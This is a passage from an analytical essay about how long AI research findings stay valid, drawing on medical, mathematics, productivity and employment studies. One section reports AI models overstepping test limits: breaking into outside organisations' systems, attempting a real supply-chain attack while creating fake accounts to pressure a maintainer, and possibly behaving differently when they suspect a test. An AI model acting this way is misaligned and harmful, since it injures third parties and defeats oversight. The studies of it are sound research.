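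Studies of jailbreaks and prompt injection have a related problem, because attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. If newer models resist the attacks from a 2023 paper, that shows only that those attacks work less well. The general finding that people can trick the models may have weakened less than the success rate of those attacks, or not at all.

### A stress test of medical models and its rerun

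One way to test whether a model has learned a skill or only a test is to change the questions and see how its score changes. Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this with medical benchmarks in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). They tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the older GPT-4o. The main questions combined a short patient description with one or more images, such as X-rays or photographs of skin.

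The researchers tested GPT-5 on 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would get 20 percent right. GPT-5 scored 66.3 percent with the images and 37.7 percent without them. Shuffling the answer options lowered its score without images to 32 percent, and then replacing all the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions lowered it to 20 percent. GPT-5 had apparently relied on the familiar set of wrong answers to beat chance without the images. With the images, the same replacement raised its score to 90.9 percent, because the wrong answers no longer fitted the picture.

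Another test kept the text of 40 questions but swapped the image so that a previously wrong option became right. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5 percent. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to link certain pictures with certain answers, but they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

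Unlike the newer models, GPT-4o usually refused to answer the 175 questions without images, so it scored 3.4 percent, far below chance. A doctor might prefer a refusal to a lucky guess. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the newer models, because the prompt told them to reply with one of the options and nothing else, and they did. Still, GPT-4o's tendency to decline to diagnose from a missing image did not carry over to GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

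Gu and colleagues posted their stress test as a preprint in September 2025, when GPT-5 was less than two months old. By the time *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026, critics could dismiss it for using old models. To test that objection, an outside user ran the study's public code on newer models. The best score on the public data rose from 69 to 79 out of 100, which the user judged still too low for reliable medical use.

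The critics were therefore right that the published scores were out of date, but the study's main warning still held. If the effect is measured as the gap between the best model's score and a perfect score, it shrank from 31 points to 21, a relative effect size of about 0.68. That is far from expired by Queen and Zou's standard. This calculation is rough, because a perfect score may be impossible if some of the answer keys are wrong, and because it compares the best models at two dates instead of fitting a trend.

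The new score comes from one person's run, and there is no agreed pass mark for "reliable medical use". Many of the benchmark questions are also available online, and Gu and colleagues warn that models may have memorised some of them during training. If the newer models had seen more of the questions than the older ones had, part of the ten-point gain doesn't reflect medical skill. The rerun is still better evidence than the complaint that prompted it, which was based only on release dates.

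### An old network against two new models

Readers who distrust results from old models usually assume that newer models would do better. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable models available that October, with a convolutional neural network (CNN), a much older kind of program. A CNN recognises images by detecting small patterns and combining them into larger ones. Lynch took Inception v3, a CNN that Google first published in 2015, and fine-tuned it (trained it further for a specific task) on 68,011 skin images, which took about twenty minutes.

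Lynch drew 200 skin lesions at random from a public collection, with fixed numbers of each diagnosis. A hundred were cancers or other lesions that needed attention, and a hundred were harmless moles or warty growths called seborrhoeic keratoses. Laboratory examination had confirmed every diagnosis. Each program received a close-up photograph and a magnified image of each lesion. All the programs chose from the same six diagnoses, though the LLMs could also answer "unsure".

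The CNN correctly diagnosed 125 of the 200 lesions, compared with 84 for GPT-6 Astra and 85 for Claude Fable 5.1. When second choices also counted, the totals were 173, 134 and 138. A lead of 40 lesions is too large to attribute to chance. The results for individual diagnoses are less certain, and they don't all favour the CNN. It identified 13 of the 30 melanomas, compared with 8 for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Fable 5.1, but both LLMs did better on actinic keratosis, a type of sun damage that can become cancerous.

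The count of correct answers also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the programs made. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, but it gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions in total, including 14 of the melanomas. The patients with those melanomas would at least have a diagnosis of cancer. The CNN got 17 melanomas wrong and labelled 14 of them harmless. A doctor who relied on the label alone might therefore do more harm with the CNN, even though it was right more often.

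Lynch deliberately chose an outdated design for the CNN but trained it anew on tens of thousands of images from the same international archive that had released the test collection. Before training, Lynch removed the test lesions and all other pictures of the same patients. The two LLMs got no examples and ran at their default settings, so the study compared a model trained for this task with general models that were not. It shows that a finding such as "a trained image classifier beats a general chatbot at naming skin lesions" can hold for models released years after a researcher first reports it. It can't show whether general models have improved at this task, because it included no older LLM.

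Specialised tools don't always outperform general models, however. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks. Both products are built on LLMs, so a new general model can overtake them at the same tasks. Lynch's CNN does one narrow task and isn't an LLM, and LLMs had not yet overcome the advantage it gained from training on skin images.

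## What an out-of-date result is still worth

Premise 3 is that a finding that doesn't carry over to newer models is worth too little to justify the study. This is most plausible for findings about what current models can do.

### A rough calculation

Suppose that a capability finding holds for 15 months from the day on which a fast team could first have posted it. The numbers are only an illustration:

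useful life = time the finding holds − delay before it appears

If a finding stays current for 15 months, a six-month delay before publication leaves nine months of use. After a two-year delay, the finding is already nine months out of date when it is published, and a larger sample or a better journal would not change that.

The calculation assumes that a finding is fully useful until its last day and worthless afterwards. Many findings fade gradually, and 11 of the 50 that Queen and Zou retested have not faded at all, so a slow study of one of those would still be useful when it was finished. The researcher would also have to know in advance that the finding would expire at 15 months. Iacono calls the "half-lives" in the paper's title a metaphor and warns that nobody can work out a general discount from a result's age in days. The calculation also assumes that a quick finding is as reliable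 as a careful one, but a quick finding that is wrong would mislead people for nine months.

Finally, premise 3 covers only readers who want to know about current models. The best reply for defenders of AI research is that other people need findings about old ones. They may need a baseline for a trend, run the old model themselves, want to hold its developer to account, or want to know whether its successor has the same fault. Premise 3 is too sweeping if it leaves out these uses, but they justify a long study only if a quick test with a date on it would not serve as well.

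### Baselines for trends

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires old scores. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The new score is enough to show that the test has become too easy, but the old one is needed to show that this took fourteen months.

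The two scores come from different versions of the test, however. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model can't score on a problem whose official answer is wrong, so the errors may have held the early scores down. But they can't explain most of the rise. The best model of July 2025 scored 5 percent, which is two or three of the 48 private problems in the old version. Even if it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have had at most 15 of the 41 private problems in the new version, or 37 percent. GPT-6 Astra's score amounts to 40 of 41. Scores had also risen on the old version, to 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

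Old scores need maintenance to stay comparable with new ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several repairs. In November 2025 Epoch let models write ten times as much text per problem, and reran some of the strongest recent models under the new limit. In January 2026 it found faults in two problems. It could regrade the stored answers to one, but for the other it had to rerun every model that had scored above 10 percent on the corrected problem. Some early results remain uncertain. Grok 4 scored 2 percent in July 2025, but network errors and timeouts affected eight of its 48 problems.

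This kind of baseline doesn't need a long study. Writing the problems took experts a lot of work, but after that each model needs only a test run and a dated entry in a table. The UK AI Security Institute has built a longer series the same way, with results on hacking exercises for models released since November 2022.

A baseline for human behaviour, such as the 2024 survey of students, is harder to replace. Epoch could rerun old models, but researchers can't now survey students as they were in 2024. They have to collect such data at the time, though it matters less how long they then take to analyse it.

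### Old and cheap models still in use

People may keep using a model after its developer has turned to a newer one. Trišović found that scientists go on publishing papers that rely on a model long after its release. Price also keeps people on weaker models. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to customers on four paid ChatGPT plans and to software developers who pay for access. The list does not include the free plan, so a study of GPT-6 Astra would not have described what free users had at that point.

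People who choose the newest model may still get answers from an older one. When a request to Claude Fable 5 set off Anthropic's safeguards, the older Opus 4.8 might answer instead, according to company documents that Iacono cites. A study of Opus 4.8 would then be the relevant one for some of the most sensitive requests.

The best configuration can also cost far more than the ordinary one. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, which academics built around the same model, answered nine correctly for $1,888. A mathematics department might reasonably choose the cheaper system, and it would then learn little about its own likely results from a study that tested only the expensive one.

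Open-weight models can stay in use longest, because a hospital or firm that has downloaded one can run the same version for years. They also tend to trail the best closed models. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap seems to be wider in mathematics. First Proof's reviewers found major errors in every answer from a system built on the open-weight Kimi K3, and judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

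Someone who runs an open-weight model may therefore learn more about its general ability from last year's results on a closed model than from this month's. Those results are only a rough guide, because two models with equal scores can have different faults. This evidence also shows that older and weaker models remain in use, but not what share of hospitals, firms or free users rely on them.

For these users, the calculation should count the time until they replace the model, even if its developer releases newer ones first. If a hospital installs a model and keeps it for three years, a two-year study that starts on the day of installation leaves a year to use the results, whereas the first calculation left none. The hospital could check the model's accuracy on its own cases much sooner, so it would need the longer study only for effects that take time to appear, such as changes in how its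 staff work.

### Holding developers to account

Axios mentions several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological injuries, and says Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been open about fixing the models in response. Those fixes may protect later users, but a court deciding what happened to an earlier user needs evidence about the version that person used, not a study of the repaired one. Powles included people who "seek redress" among those at a disadvantage to the companies.

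Old records can also reveal harm that nobody noticed at the time. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Newer Claude models were available by then, but the owners of the system that Opus 4.6 had entered still needed to know, and Anthropic notified them.

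Anthropic could do this because it had kept the transcripts. Its staff found the fourth incident seven months after it happened, without a long study. However, the case gives some support for thoroughness. Anthropic explains that it first searched with a faster method, partly to disclose the incidents quickly, and that this method missed one. The more thorough search took weeks, still far less than the two years in the calculation.

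The lawsuits may require slower research. A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote to someone, but not what that person would have done without it. To learn whether a certain kind of conversation makes people worse off, researchers have to study people, and the answer may still matter in court after the company has withdrawn the model.

### Replaying an old failure

Researchers can turn one model's failure into a test for later models. In July 2026, UK AISI tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic. In the worst case, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people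 use. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack and let the model continue, while another program made up realistic responses. Some edits stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every sample, even after 16 such edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Of the other models they tested, only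 Opus 5.5 never attacked.

They then ran eight models through 100 new scenarios of the same kind. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
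| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, while OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release. In both cases, a result from an old model would have been a poor predictor of how later models behaved, but the researchers knew from the old failure what to look for.

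It is less clear that the newer Claude models are safer. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 percent of its runs, and the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models behave better or are just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem, because it stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt, so 32 percent may overestimate how often it would attack real targets.

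The problem may grow. In Anthropic's behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared to influence its choices in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of how this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

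A model can also pass a test based on one incident and fail a test based on another. OpenAI built its own test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none, but GPT-6 Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in UK AISI's scenarios. The tests use different situations and count different things, so both results can be right, but neither would be enough to show that GPT-6 Astra is safe.

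UK AISI published its analysis within three months of the incident. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how UK AISI had already tested that model for the same kind of attack before its public release. A two-year investigation would have come too late for every model in the table. The researchers needed a full transcript, including the model's reasoning, because they could not have rebuilt the situation from a score.

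### When readers take an old result for a current one

An old result that names its model and date, like Iacono's example of GPT-4o scoring 68 percent in September 2024, can still serve as a baseline, as evidence in a dispute about that model, or as advice to someone who still runs it. Rewording it as "AI scores 68 percent" removes those uses and misleads readers about newer models.

An estimated 52.5 percent of the abstracts that Gringras and Salahshoor audited use the broader wording, and it seems to be becoming more common. Without correction for classification errors, the odds that an abstract used it rose by about 23 percent with each year of publication.

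Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the danger with an invented example. A clinical team tests GPT-4o mini without web search, other tools or extended reasoning, and writes in its abstract that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor reads both and reasonably concludes that no language model can diagnose patients. Gringras and Salahshoor did not trace any real finding through these steps, so the example shows how the harm could happen but not how often it does.

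Treating an out-of-date result as current can lead to a large error. On one coding benchmark, GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 74.9 percent, according to figures that Iacono collected from OpenAI. The test setups differed, so not all of the gain comes from the model. Still, a manager who took the first figure as current would expect failure on most tasks, when GPT-5 solved about three quarters of them.

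That manager might miss out on a useful tool, but an outdated reassuring result can be more dangerous. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in UK AISI's scenarios, and someone who remembered this as "OpenAI's models don't attack outsiders" might give GPT-6 Astra access to systems it shouldn't have.

Faster publication would reduce this harm only at first. A paper that is current when it appears will still be online three years later, and if its abstract refers only to "AI", people who find it then will be misled. A long study with its model and dates in the abstract is safer to cite than a fast one without them.

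## Studies of people that take months or years

The usual defence of long studies of people is that diseases, skills, habits and labour markets change slowly, and researchers can't hurry them. A laboratory can test a new model on the day of its release, but nobody can find out that day whether two years of using it will weaken a programmer's skills. Anyone who argues this way is denying premise 3, because a late finding is worth having if no quicker test can supply it.

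So far, the argument shows only that such a study has to be long. The wait may still be wasted if the result is about software that nobody runs any more. The defence works only if something the researchers learned still applies after the version they tested is out of use.

### Waiting for the cancers that screening missed

Studies of breast screening involve a delay that more funding can't remove. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and radiologists are scarce. A Swedish randomised trial called MASAI tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual double reading between April 2021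 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for double reading. This percentage is the sensitivity:

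sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnoses before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Sweden invites most eligible women every 18 months to two years, so the researchers had to wait about that long after the last mammogram to count the interval cancers, which they needed to calculate the sensitivity.

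HealthDay (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12 percent. In groups of this size, that is about 82 and 93 women. The difference of 11 is not statistically significant, because chance alone would typically move the difference between two such counts by about 13. The trial did meet its main standard, that AI-supported screening not be worse than double reading by more than a small margin.

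Working backwards through the formula gives about 338 cancers found by screening in the AI group and 262 in the other. That agrees with the 29 percent increase in detection from an earlier analysis of the trial. Finding the extra 76 cancers did not bring more false alarms. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 98.5 percent of the women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. But some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. If most of the extra 76 had been fast-growing cancers, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. The numbers are small enough that the true reduction could be a good deal larger, but many of the extra cancers were probably ones that the next screening would have found, or that would have stayed harmless. Telling those two kinds apart would take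 even longer follow-up, and a newer AI model would not speed it up.

The researchers published their earlier results without waiting for the slowest one. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that in 2023 they published a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload, and later an increase in detection. About 37 months passed between the last woman's screening and the *Lancet* paper. Two years of that were follow-up, so faster publishing could have shortened only the remaining 13 months or so of analysis, writing and review.

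The researchers tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a program made by ScreenPoint Medical (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). That software has aged, and a clinic that buys a later version can't assume that it will get the same figures. But the mammograms still exist, and the researchers now know which women went on to develop cancer. They could run a later version on the same images and see whether it gives high scores to the women whose cancers screening missed. That would not show how radiologists respond to the new version, but it would answer the most important question about the software without another two-year wait.

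MASAI is therefore strong evidence in defence of long studies, but it is also an easy case. Transpara does one task, so a new version is likely to do the same task better or worse, whereas a chatbot can gain web search or memory between versions and become a different kind of product. The health service also decided how each mammogram would be read, and the women could not switch to the other method partway through.

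### The gap between chatbots and the people using them

The volunteers' part of the Oxford trial took only eight weeks, and Bean and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in April 2025, ten months before the journal published it. Anyone defending the trial has to argue that users' behaviour changes less from one model to the next than the models do, because the argument that some effects take years to appear doesn't apply to a trial this short.

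Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Volunteers decided what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced them. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Most people in the control group relied on an internet search or their own knowledge.

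The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of the volunteers with chatbots. The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to reach the volunteers' answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a volunteer | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
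| Volunteer names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often when talking with volunteers than it identified one when working alone, and the rate in the volunteers' own answers was at least another 31 points lower. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when working alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition to volunteers most often. The margins of error overlap, so this does not prove that Command R+ was better at conversation, but one would not expect this result if the models' lack of knowledge were the main obstacle.

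Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the volunteer's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those volunteers mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two volunteers described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Across all the conversations, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which about a third were relevant. Of the conditions in the volunteers' final answers, 38.7 percent were relevant, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

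More medical knowledge could do very little to help people name conditions, since even a perfect score would add only five points to what the models already managed alone. To close the gap, a newer model would have to ask for the missing symptoms, offer fewer wrong suggestions and make the right one harder to overlook. Developers can train models to do these things, so the gap is not a permanent fact about human beings. Critics of the trial have a stronger case on choosing what to do, because the models alone were right only 56.3 percent of the time, which left newer ones plenty of room to give better advice.

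Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which trained professionals had similar trouble. Radiologists did no better at reading chest X-rays with AI than without it, and physicians with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. This makes it less likely that the Oxford result came from inexperienced volunteers or from a quirk of GPT-4o. The studies are older than the trial, though, so they can't show that the gap remains in newer models.

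Only a trial with people can show that. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, who co-supervised the trial, compared such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because a chatbot needs testing again when it changes. But an online trial like this one is cheap compared with most trials of medicines, so rerunning it every year or two seems realistic.

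A rerun would face another problem, because the control group's habits may also have changed. By the time of the trial, about one in six American adults already consulted a chatbot about their health at least once a month. If researchers again told a control group to use whatever they normally use at home, more of them might use a chatbot. The difference between the groups could then shrink even if chatbots had become no more helpful.

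### When nobody wants to be in the comparison group

In METR's experiments with software developers, the comparison group became almost impossible to maintain. The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Fortune reported that METR enlisted 16 experienced developers, who expected AI to speed up their work. They listed real tasks from their own open-source projects, and for each task METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they could, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed AI had made them roughly 20 percent faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

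AI coding tools improved quickly in the following months, and METR began a second trial in August. In it, 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the data were unreliable, mainly because developers were declining to take part to avoid working without AI.

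Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did take part told METR that they had kept tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to two hours each. The developer doesn't want to do those four without AI, so submits only one of them along with the other six.

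| | Number of tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the developer's work | 10 | 100 | 68 | 32% |
| Tasks submitted to the trial | 7 | 70 | 62 | 11% |

Assigning the seven tasks at random does not remove the selection bias, because the developer chose them before METR randomized them. With more participants like this one, the estimate would be more precise but still biased. The example also leaves out the developers who refused to join at all, who probably expected the most from AI.

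In the raw results from METR (2026), tasks took 18 percent less time with AI among the ten returning developers and 4 percent less among the new ones. Both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit, but that the bias has a limit because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and some worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so the lower pay may also explain part of the developers' reluctance.

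A reanalysis of the data fits the explanation that developers held back the tasks where AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI sped up the work by 6 percent overall, but by 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted that it would save substantial time. If developers can tell in advance where AI will help, and hold back many of those tasks, the average speedup on the remaining tasks will be too low.

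METR has since tried to do without a comparison group, but the results are hard to interpret. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, a coding agent, and used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but the researcher believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a broader METR assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

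METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They reported a median increase of between 1.4 and 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Participants also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey asked different people about value instead of speed. But without the trial, researchers would have no measurement from that period to compare with people's memories.

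In November, METR reported on a new study design that no longer requires anyone to work without AI. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone works on the same task, participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. However, the pilot covers only one task, and it measures how much faster people are with a newer model than with an older one, not how much faster they are than with no AI. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 by the time the results came out.

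The hardest of these cases for defenders of long studies is the one in which too few people will join the comparison group. Researchers could have dealt with a change of model by recording the version, but they can't make up for missing participants that way. The problem is worse for effects that take years to appear. To learn whether AI erodes programming skills, researchers would want some developers to work without it for two years, but METR could not persuade enough developers to do even half their tasks without AI, even for pay. METR also expects such trials to become more expensive, because working without AI will take more extra effort as the tools improve.

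The same difficulty makes the first trial more valuable. Its 19 percent figure no longer applied to current tools within a year, but the trial is one of the few careful measurements of how experienced developers worked with and without AI when both were still normal. Nobody can repeat it now with similar people under similar conditions. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed may have held up better, but METR has not shown that it applies to newer tools, because that would also require a sound comparison with working without AI.

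### Counting jobs while the AI changes

Researchers can count jobs without anyone having to stop using AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compare how employment in those groups has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

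Between 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The researchers therefore put employment of young workers in exposed jobs 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

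Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them losing or leaving their jobs. That helps explain why the effect appears slowly. A firm that stops hiring graduates still employs last year's graduates, and its number of young workers falls only as they turn 26 or leave. A study of the first six months after ChatGPT's release could easily have missed the effect, even with good data.

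This is a repeated study, so readers have to check that successive results measure the same thing. The first version, with data to July 2025, reported a gap of 13 percent. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the November version, reported 16 percent, and the figure is now 19. The first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, while the latest is a plain comparison. By the new measure, the gap in July 2025 was 15 percent, so it has grown by four points in less than a year, rather than six.

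The exposure ratings are the part most likely to become outdated, because the main ones are based on what GPT-4 could do. An occupation that seemed safe from GPT-4 may not be safe from a model that can work alone for hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with records of what people use Claude for, including data released in April 2026. Employment of young workers still fell most in occupations where people use AI heavily, and where they mainly use it to do tasks in place of a worker. In the newer data, the results were less clear for occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work.

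Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In a longer-running sample, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only about nine points after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation had been to college. Education, rather than AI, might explain the gap. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education might also remove part of AI's effect.

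METR used random assignment but lost its comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still have a comparison group, but people weren't randomly assigned to it, so their study shows what happened to young workers better than it shows why. A government deciding whether to help graduates find their first jobs can still use the study without knowing which version of which model the workers' employers had bought.

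### Harms that build up over months

A person's relationship with a chatbot can also change slowly. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests miss this because they usually judge one response or one conversation at a time. The researchers are at Google and Google DeepMind, and two also list university affiliations. They propose studying "longitudinal effects", which appear or grow stronger only as people keep using a chatbot.

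They sort the possible harms into four kinds. Socio-affective harms involve feelings and relationships, such as loneliness or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Cognitive harms include losing a skill after long reliance on AI, much as some people's sense of direction seems to suffer when they rely on satellite navigation. Epistemic harms are gradual changes in someone's beliefs, including the reinforcement of delusions. Clinical harms include addictive use and worsening mental illness.

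One of their examples shows how a test of a single conversation can fail. Someone who mentions signs of depression ten times in one conversation may just be curious about the subject, but the same ten remarks spread over ten weekly conversations may point to a serious and lasting problem. The amount of text is about the same, so a model that ignores dates could treat the two cases alike. A safety test made up of separate prompts could not distinguish them.

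Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways to collect evidence. In a randomised trial, researchers can choose the model, keep its settings fixed and give volunteers the same questionnaires at regular intervals. But volunteers drop out, and those who stay may behave differently because they know they are being recorded. Field studies are more realistic because they follow ordinary use, but they can't establish cause and effect. AI companies also hold most of the data. In simulations, one language model plays the user while another plays the chatbot. This lets researchers explore dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, but simulated users become less realistic as the simulated period gets longer. The Oxford trial is another reason to be cautious about simulations, because its simulated patients did better than real people even in a short conversation.

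The proposal makes a good case that tests of single prompts can't rule these harms out, but it offers much less evidence about how common or serious they are. The five controlled studies it describes lasted three to twelve weeks, which may be long enough to measure a change in mood but provides little evidence about losing a skill over several years. Chatbots have been popular since late 2022, so a lack of time doesn't fully explain the lack of longer trials. Such trials are also expensive, volunteers drop out, and the companies that could most easily follow their users rarely share the data.

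Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating the chatbot as an intervention, like a medicine or a course of therapy, and measuring what it does to people. This fits the defence of long studies, because questionnaires for loneliness or well-being can stay the same when the model changes. But it also raises an awkward question about what the intervention is.

### If the model changes halfway through

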